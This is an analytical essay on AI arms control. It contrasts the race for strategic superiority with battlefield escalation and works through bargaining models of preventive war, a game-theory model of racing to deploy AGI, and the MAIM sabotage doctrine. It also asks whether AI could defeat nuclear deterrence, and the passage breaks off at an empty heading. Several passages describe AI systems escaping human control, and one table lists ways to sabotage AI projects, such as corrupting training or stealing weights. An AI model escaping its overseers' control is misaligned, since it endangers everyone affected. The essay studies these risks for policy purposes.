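# Racing for Strategic Superiority and Battlefield Escalation as Targets of AI Arms Control

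## What are the two dangers, and what would each kind of arms control limit?

AI arms control is cooperation between rival states to restrain the artificial intelligence they build or how their armed forces use it. On 20 November 2026, a CNBC interviewer asked US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit AI in major military actions while also winning the AI race. Bessent replied that the question had "two very different" components, as Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times. One was the race, about which he said, "We must stay ahead." The other was human control of military decisions, on which Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached an understanding in Shenzhen the day before.

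Bessent was defending a policy, and he wanted to show that Washington could accept a rule about people and machines in war without giving up anything in the race. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The distinction is still a good place to begin, because each half involves a different route to war and a different kind of limit.

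The race for strategic superiority could lead to war if a government comes to believe that a rival will soon have AI powerful enough to dictate terms to everyone else permanently. That government may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Compute limits, which restrict how much computing power anyone may use, and laboratory limits, which restrict what the leading developers may train, would slow or cap the development that the government fears.

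Battlefield escalation is a nearer-term danger. Armed forces are handing more warning, targeting and command work to software. A system could misread a radar track, or two automated systems could respond to each other's moves, and fighting could start or spread before anyone understands what is happening. In a 2021 position paper, quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China's government named "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts" as dangers of military AI. Use restrictions address this danger by limiting what armed forces may do with AI. In 2024, the United States and China agreed on one such limit, that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

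### What counts as arms control

The phrase "arms control" dates from the Cold War, and the people who gave it its modern sense meant more than cutting the number of weapons. Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, collected their definitions in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). The one that lasted came from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961. They started from the observation that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Donald Brennan's definition, from the same year, included the development, deployment and "utilization" of forces. It covers both kinds of AI limit, since compute and laboratory limits govern development, while restrictions on use govern utilization.

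Lonergan defines arms control more narrowly. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. She does not count these as arms control, because they would not restrain anyone's innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they come without enforcement or verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement). She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and so perhaps make an accidental war less likely. By her test, an unverified promise to keep people in charge of weapons would not be arms control either. The broader definition is more useful here because most of the proposed use restrictions are promises of that kind. Under that definition, her objection is about how well the promises work, which is where it is strongest.

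Arms control also differs from disarmament. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep the power to destroy each other and asked how they could make that situation less dangerous. Sometimes the answer might be more weapons of a safer type. He listed several interests the two enemies shared, and two of them correspond closely to the two dangers of AI. Both sides gained from reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage, "even if common to both sides, increases the likelihood of war." Both also gained from avoiding the "false alarm, panic, misunderstanding, or loss of control" that could start an unplanned war.

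The superpowers later signed agreements of both kinds. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces the Moscow–Washington hotline to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had shown that the two leaders badly needed a way to reach each other quickly. In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side pledged to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) addressed the arms race itself. According to its preamble, limits on missile defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and so make nuclear war less likely.

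The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) included both aims. The two governments committed to "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike" and, in a separate clause, promised measures against nuclear war by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". Curiously, the drafters listed a breakthrough with accidents, whereas in the argument over AI people fear that the race will produce one.

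### Reasons to strike first

Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the classic example of arms control meant to preserve it. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a surprise strike. A state with such a shield would therefore have more to gain from striking first, and its rival would know it. Limiting defences on both sides removed that incentive. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control at the end of the Cold War, questions the usual view that American policy followed this theory.

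Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, makes stability possible. The United States acquired an especially robust form of it in the autumn of 1960, when its first submarine armed with nuclear missiles went on patrol. Schelling's essay, published that same season, explains that an enemy could not easily destroy such submarines in a surprise attack, so their crews had no need to fire in a hurry on an ambiguous warning. But he added that one could also see the submarine as a way of getting close for a strike without warning. He argued that it takes analysis to tell whether a weapon is stabilizing, and that the answer can change within a year as the technology develops.

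A preventive war is one that the attacker begins now because it expects to be much weaker later. Sparta's war against Athens in 431 BC is the oldest standard example. In Thucydides' account, the Spartans feared the growth of Athenian power and fought before it could grow further. They did not need to believe that Athens was about to attack. A deal can fail to prevent such a war because the rising state has no way to bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Scholars call this the commitment problem.

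A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is one launched because the attacker believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, which began the Six-Day War after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack, but the strikes were pre-emptive if Israel believed that it did. Washington and Moscow first used their hotline during this war, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

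The practical difference between preventive war and pre-emption is how long a government has to decide. A government considering preventive war is looking years ahead and can usually take another month to think, while one considering pre-emption may have minutes. Fear of losing the AI race mostly raises the risk of preventive war, while faulty or hasty military AI mostly raises the risk of pre-emption and of fighting that nobody ordered.

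### What the race is about

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of these operations on thousands of specialized chips, so a limit on compute can be applied to physical hardware.

A frontier laboratory is a developer that trains the most capable models of its day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six companies that met US officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss a White House accord on AI safety. Five of them are frontier laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes the chips.

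Limits on AI meant to reduce the risk of war would also have to cover commercial laboratories. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined, and often so nearly identical in function, that inspectors could not police one without prying into the other. They conclude that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Anyone who still favours limits on compute and laboratories would therefore need rules that apply whatever the purpose of the training, and those rules would affect ordinary business.

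The United States uses export controls to keep its lead by denying China advanced chips, whereas an arms control limit on compute would bind the United States as well.

Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match the most competent people at most such tasks. No one has built a superintelligence. The Trump administration, however, now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, and Bessent meant it that way when he said that no SI should act on its own in major military actions.

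The worry about a race depends on how quickly AI might advance. If AI systems become good enough to do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and progress could accelerate in an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to have an effect, because they must first go through procurement and production. But if an explosion did happen, a lead of months might become a gap that no rival could close.

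A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that a state can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" is a loose version of the idea. The stricter version usually involves nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that superintelligence might remove an adversary's second-strike capability, either by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that any AI could do this reliably against a well-prepared nuclear state. Such a state could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them, he argues, and the attacker could never rehearse the real attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a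 government could start a preventive war over an advantage that was never going to exist.

### The two dangers compared

| Danger | Who makes the dangerous decision? | Is it deliberate? | What does it depend on? | Which limit is aimed at it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for strategic superiority | Heads of government and their closest advisers | Yes. They choose war after weighing it against falling behind | A belief that a rival's lead is near, that it would be decisive and lasting, and that an attack could stop it | Compute and laboratory limits |
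| Battlefield escalation | Commanders and operators short of time, leaders acting on machine advice, or an automated system with nobody intervening | Often not. Even a deliberate order may rest on a machine's error | How much of warning, targeting and command the armed forces have handed to AI, and how much time people have to check it | Use restrictions |

The categories overlap. If an AI system gives a false warning of attack and a president responds by ordering a launch, the error is an accident, the order is deliberate, and the result is a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who was doing nothing. Schelling argued in 1960 that false alarms are most dangerous when both sides think it better to strike first than second. If a lead in AI threatened one side's submarines, that side would have more reason to act on a doubtful warning, so the race for superiority would also raise the risk of escalation.

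Rendall and colleagues also expect the race to speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Bessent's claim that human control has "nothing to do with competition" is therefore too strong. As he said, a government can sign a use restriction without slowing its laboratories, but it may find the restriction harder to keep the further behind it feels.

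The table does not cover one major fear about advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with people losing control of superintelligent systems, whichever state built them and whether or not anyone went to war. Limits on compute and laboratories would also address that danger, so a government might want them even if it thought a preventive war over AI was far-fetched.

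## How could fear of losing the AI race lead a state to attack?

A preventive war over AI can seem far-fetched because war is wasteful. The two sides lose people, money and cities and then divide what remains, when they could have agreed on much the same division beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence, set out this puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both states would prefer to a risky and costly fight. Anyone who thinks that rational governments might go to war over AI has to explain why they would fail to reach such a settlement.

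The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the example of Strongland, a country with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. Suppose that in a war each country would suffer losses worth a tenth of what they are fighting over. By fighting, Strongland would end up with 70 per cent of that value on average, and Weakville with 10 per cent. Both therefore do better under any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 per cent, a span political scientists call the bargaining range. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005), a set of university lecture notes, starts from the premise that such a range always exists. The losses from fighting create it, so the more destructive the war, the wider the range.

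Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and each has a motive to exaggerate them, so the two may disagree about who would win. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks this uncertainty is the main danger of the AI race. States could easily misjudge their rivals' progress during a long, uncertain period before AGI, and she concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage expects speed to make things worse, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

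The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when nobody is mistaken about anything. Suppose two states are evenly matched today, but one will soon be able to win almost any war. The rising state would like to avoid a fight now, so it promises its rival generous terms later. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand more, because its rival will no longer be able to do better by fighting. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state may decide to fight at today's odds rather than depend on its rival's goodwill. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell as the canonical example of a shift in power that leads to war between fully informed states.

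Instead of fighting, two states could share control of a superintelligence, or the winner of the race could compensate the loser, but the winner would have to keep its side of the deal after the loser could no longer enforce it. Patell and Guest add that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage, and that even a sincere one might change its mind, or lose office, once it had that much power.

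### The condition for an attack

A small model shows how big the shift in power has to be to lead a state to attack. Let everything the two states are contesting, now and in the future, be worth 1. A share d of that value lies after the shift and 1 − d lies before it, so d is the weight the states put on the future. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p1 before the shift and p2 after it. Fighting would cause losses of cA for the rising state and cB for the declining state, both as shares of everything at stake. The winner would take everything for good.

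If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and pays the cost of war, so it can expect

1 − p1 − cB.

Now take the best deal that it could get by keeping the peace. Before the shift, the rising state might be so keen to avoid a war that it concedes everything, which is worth 1 − d. After the shift, the rising state could get p2 − cA by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state with at most 1 − p2 + cA. Peace is therefore worth at most

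(1 − d) + d × (1 − p2 + cA).

The declining state attacks if war is worth more to it than even this very generous peace. After cancelling and rearranging, the condition is

d × p2 − p1 > cB + d × cA.

The left side is the rising state's gain in power, with the later odds weighted by d. The right side is what fighting would waste. It includes the rising state's cost, cA, because a state that dreads war will make some concessions to avoid it, however strong it has become.

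If p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.95 and d = 0.95, the states are evenly matched today, the rising state will soon be almost sure to win, and nearly all the value lies after the shift. The left side is 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.5, or about 0.40. If a war would cost each side 0.1, the right side is 0.195 and the declining state attacks, because it can expect 0.40 from fighting and no more than 0.19 from peace. If a war would cost each side 0.6, the right side is 1.17 and the declining state keeps the peace, because its expected payoff from fighting is negative. When the costs are equal, the declining state attacks only if war would cost each side less than about 0.21.

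A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so nuclear weapons should deter a preventive attack. The relevant deterrent is the rising state's existing arsenal, which protects its laboratories while they work. Even if AI would make a later war costless for the rising state (cA = 0), a declining state that expected to lose 0.6 would still not attack.

That conclusion depends on the attack being a full-scale war. A declining state might instead try only to wreck its rival's AI project. Suppose a successful strike would hold the odds at 0.5 and cost the attacker 0.05 of what is at stake if it stayed limited, but carried some risk of a nuclear war costing 0.6. If the rising state could later fight at a cost of 0.1, the strike would be worth making up to a 47 per cent risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war would cost everything at stake, the tolerable risk falls to about 27 per cent. These inputs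 are invented, and the calculation makes the strong assumption that the strike works. But a nuclear-armed government could still convince itself to attack if it believed it could keep the attack small.

The speed of the shift matters too. If the change came more slowly, so that 30 per cent of the value lay before it instead of 5 per cent, d would be 0.7. If each side also lost only 0.1 by fighting, the left side would be 0.165 and the right side 0.17, and peace would just hold. This is why people who fear preventive war worry so much about an intelligence explosion, and why the main sceptical argument is that there will not be one. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with some fields changing much sooner than others.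 In that case no government would face a last chance to act. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

Mazarr, like Mueller, accepts that leaders' beliefs matter as well as the technology. In the condition, p2 and d are the declining state's own estimates, which may be wrong.

### Why both sides keep racing

The bargaining model takes the shift in power as given. It leaves open why the leading state would not simply slow down, since racing could bring on a war and might also produce an AI that nobody can control. David Tan, a finance scholar, offers an answer to the puzzle. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Whoever goes first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI does what its makers intended and is worth V, of which the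 state that came second gets a share S. Otherwise the AI escapes control and each state suffers a ruinous loss, R. The two payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × R − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × R

The ruin term is the same in both lines. A state choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it, however large R is, and will go first whenever V is more than I / ((1 − 2S) × π). But leading is worth more than nothing only if V is also above a higher threshold, in which R does appear. Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region":

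I / ((1 − 2S) × π) < V < (I + (1 − π) × R) / ((1 − S) × π)

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the winner keeps all of it, deployment costs 10, and there is a one-in-five chance of ruin, in which each state would lose 1,000. Leading is then worth −130 and following −200, so each state hurries to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. With these numbers, the suicide region, the range of prize values for which states race at an expected loss, runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If each state would lose 2,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 512.5. Raising the harm from ruin therefore makes more races irrational but does not stop any of them. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

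The result depends on comparing leading with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy. If neither state did, each would get zero, which is much better than −130. Tan says his model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He compares it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by RAND in 2025, in which the states have not yet started racing. There, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the gain from being first. The two models are compatible because fear of disaster can support a halt only while each government is confident that the other has halted too.

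Inspections could supply some of that confidence. Tan thinks they would calm the race in its early stages but might speed it up near the end, when a lagging state could see that its rival was about to win and deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. He would therefore combine inspections with a treaty to share the prize. In the example above, the winner would have to give the loser about 49 per cent of the prize to close the suicide region. Because of the commitment problem, the loser would have strong reason to doubt that the winner would keep such a large promise.

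Good intentions do not necessarily help either, because a government that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If each state in the example put its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the advantage of leading over following would grow from 70 to 170. The more a state feared AI, the greater this premium would be.

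Tan's model makes a bleak result more likely by assuming that the two states face identical odds and would suffer equally, and that the winner takes almost everything. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also use game theory in *The Manhattan Trap*, which appears in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, but they conclude that the race is self-defeating because it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI. Tan would not disagree about the outcome, but he claims that states could see all this and race anyway.

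His two states also have no way of stopping each other, since each can only lead or follow. A real government that was falling behind could try to break its rival's project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endangers everyone if it loses control. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage the project before it gets that far, and they argue that a state that expects sabotage may decide not to race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could still retaliate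 after a nuclear attack.

They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

| Rung | What the attacker might do | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, hack their phones, spy on their buildings | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), corrupt its training, make chips fail more often | Perhaps not, because training runs also go wrong by themselves |
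| Overt cyberattack | Delete code, or attack the cooling and power of data centres | Yes, though it might not know who was responsible |
| Strikes on data centres | Bomb the buildings or the power plants that supply them | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers would probably not need bombs. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also considers the possibility that attackers would assassinate leading researchers or detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks each more extreme step is much less likely.

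MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice. The prediction is based on how exposed AI development is. The largest data centres are hot and easy to find, and nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to keep AI development exposed by agreeing not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, build large data centres far from cities, develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles, and open their facilities to inspection. Inspectors might use AI systems to check a site and report only whether it was obeying the rules.

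"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the AI project most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It describes a hypothetical system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if that made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

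In the bargaining model, the best argument for MAIM is that it substitutes for trust. A leading state cannot prove that it will behave well once it is dominant, but it can leave its data centres exposed so that its rival can still stop it. This works only while they stay exposed. If the leader gets far enough ahead to protect its data centres or disable the attacker, the rival can no longer stop it and the original commitment problem returns.

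MAIM also works by making preventive attacks less damaging to the attacker. The lower rungs of its escalation ladder reduce cB, the expected losses that hold the declining state back. That should discourage racing, but if a state races anyway, an attack becomes more likely.

### Would the threat work?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat of such an attack is not credible. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence quickly could prevent the attack. This objection is stronger against missile strikes than against sabotage. An attacker that only wanted a delay might need to damage just one critical training run or a few power stations, although it would have to attack again to prolong the delay.

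The RAND critics also doubt that a credible threat of attack would deter a state from continuing its AI project. The state loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, likewise argued that the losses from sabotage would be too small to deter a determined racer.

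Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even when it does not stop the race. A racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, and might avoid the riskiest methods if it knew they would provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. This answers only part of the objection, because extra cost and delay are useful but do not create a stalemate in which no power dares to try for superiority. Only the upper rungs of the escalation ladder would impose a loss clearly worse than losing the project, and those rungs carry the greatest risk of nuclear war.

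A government also needs to know what would trigger an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, and Delaney points out that a state could expand its computing power and training runs a little at a time, leaving its rival no clear moment to intervene. Abecassis worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme is a usable red line, and that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, according to most projections. If that proved too late, states could agree on an earlier line.

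They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies. The comparison is helpful, but it makes violations of MAIM's red line seem easier to detect than they are. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a laboratory that gives its AI systems a little more of the research each month produces no comparable event. "Fully autonomous" describes the end of a gradual process, so leaders might agree on the line and still disagree about whether someone had crossed it.

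Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM requires each state to follow the other's progress reliably, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. The RAND critics expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself. They argue that without MAIM, states would know just as little about each other's progress and would have no agreed escalation ladder or inspections. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' work.

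They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for dangers that would exist anyway. But they also say that early, limited attacks can serve as a message that a rival has gone too far. The covert attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are attractive because the victim may mistake them for ordinary technical faults, in which case it will not receive the message. To get the message across, the attacker would have to move to a visible attack or announce what it had done.

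The comparison with mutual assured destruction is not very reassuring either. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a victim could reliably identify its attacker or that retaliation would be as certain as it is with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) needs neither, because a state would attack a dangerous project preventively, without waiting to be attacked. Mazarr sees this as the problem. The Cold War balance held because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so. By Schelling's reasoning about the advantage of striking first, this would make war more likely, at least if the strikes could not be confined to AI.

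Delaney has tried to put numbers on the prediction. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. On the same figures, there is about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This includes the cases that would lead to war, but also those in which Washington carries on in better-protected data centres. These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

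The RAND researchers want to make attacks futile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening its facilities while promising not to attack anyone else's. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, and the bargaining model helps explain the merits of both approaches. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike by making success less likely. But it also removes the rival's last means of stopping a project it fears, so it would reassure only a rival that did not expect the project to be decisive. The transition could be the most dangerous part. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a frightened rival would have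 several years to watch the construction and a strong reason to strike before it ended.

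## Would a lead in AI be decisive, and would a rival strike to stop it?

A government would have little reason to bomb a rival's data centres unless it thought the AI inside them could leave it defenceless. The idea that AI could do this owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By his standard, the leader would have to be able to achieve "complete world domination", a phrase that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote in *Against racing to AGI*. Before criticizing the idea, they explain the argument that AI able to do most human work would speed up science and the economy, and that a state with an overwhelming lead in both would soon have an overwhelming military lead too.

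Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an especially bold case that a lead in AI would be decisive in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while the American-led coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligent systems did military research, a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided war, and that a few months might be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion.

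But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If it had been able to destroy a few American cities, the coalition would have had to think much harder about how far to push. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would let a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces as well. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about this, and Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the nuclear powers since the late 1950s.

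A state could try to remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying its nuclear weapons before launch, shooting down the missiles in flight, or cutting the links between leaders and their forces. A surge in industrial output might help with all of these, and also allow a state to win without disabling the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Finding every submarine and launcher

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how AI could help find submarines and truck-mounted missiles. A submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and it may leave a faint wake that satellite radar can detect. AI could combine these weak signals and direct underwater drones to follow anything suspicious. Russia and China carry some of their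 missiles on large trucks. Spy satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study, and AI could go through them quickly. An attacker would probably bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so narrowing that area would also save warheads.

Winter-Levy considers the search for trucks a natural use of AI, but he doubts that AI would be good enough at finding either trucks or submarines. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. It could also hide its trucks under netting, move them at night, drive them faster or build dummies. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a state far behind in AI could still use them.

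The attacker would also have to find everything at once, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose a state has six submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 106 is 0.99 to the power of 106, or about 34 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target. Real failures would probably come in clusters, because a dummy that fooled the sensors once would fool them again. At the same average accuracy, clustering would make complete success more likely, but more weapons would survive when the attack failed.

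These numbers also depend on the attacker knowing its own accuracy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that the attacker could not know this, because nobody could rehearse an attack with thousands of uncertain steps. He draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks that when an opponent is determined to deceive, combining sensor data may be impossible for any computer because the necessary information is missing. Even a very intelligent machine could not predict where a truck would go if its driver tossed a coin at each junction.

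The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, so the side hiding its weapons can fall behind for years. But Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

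Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for other states to respond, could change the calculation. The argument for countermeasures depends on the defender having time to adopt them and knowing that it needs them. A navy might not quieten its submarines or change their routes if it did not know the enemy could follow them.

### Shooting down what is left

An attacker might not need to destroy every missile if it could intercept the few that survived. This was the fear behind the 1972 limits on missile defences. Combining a strike with interception makes the case for a decisive advantage stronger than either would alone. In the example above, about one weapon survives on average, and Lalwani thinks that the United States could probably stop a single long-range missile today.

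A missile defense system's chances would fall sharply against a larger salvo. Warheads travel at around 20 times the speed of sound, and a missile fired from Russia or China would take less than 30 minutes to reach the United States. Attackers can add decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable training data, which rivals could corrupt by staging misleading missile tests.

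Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to overcome the cost problem by building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also notes that Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of a large Iranian missile and drone attack in April 2024. However, Israel is small and was defending against conventional weapons. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still let ten through.

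Factories on that scale would take time to build, and a rival would notice them. The rival could respond by building more missiles or finding another way to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. He is probably right that such methods would be very hard to stop completely. They would also make the world more dangerous, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city is much harder for a government to guard and control than a missile in a silo.

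### Silencing the commanders

A cyberattack on nuclear command and control might be a more promising route. Winter-Levy calls it the largest area of uncertainty and the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, because AI is already changing hacking. An attacker might blind early-warning systems or block a launch order long enough to hunt down the weapons.

Permanently silencing a nuclear state would be much harder. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. Engineers can disconnect critical equipment from outside networks, and defenders would have AI too. An attacker could not safely test its malware on the real target, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation.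 British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union also had an automatic backup system called Dead Hand.

A government afraid of losing contact with its forces might hand more authority to commanders or machines in advance. This would help preserve deterrence but make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

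### Outproducing the enemy

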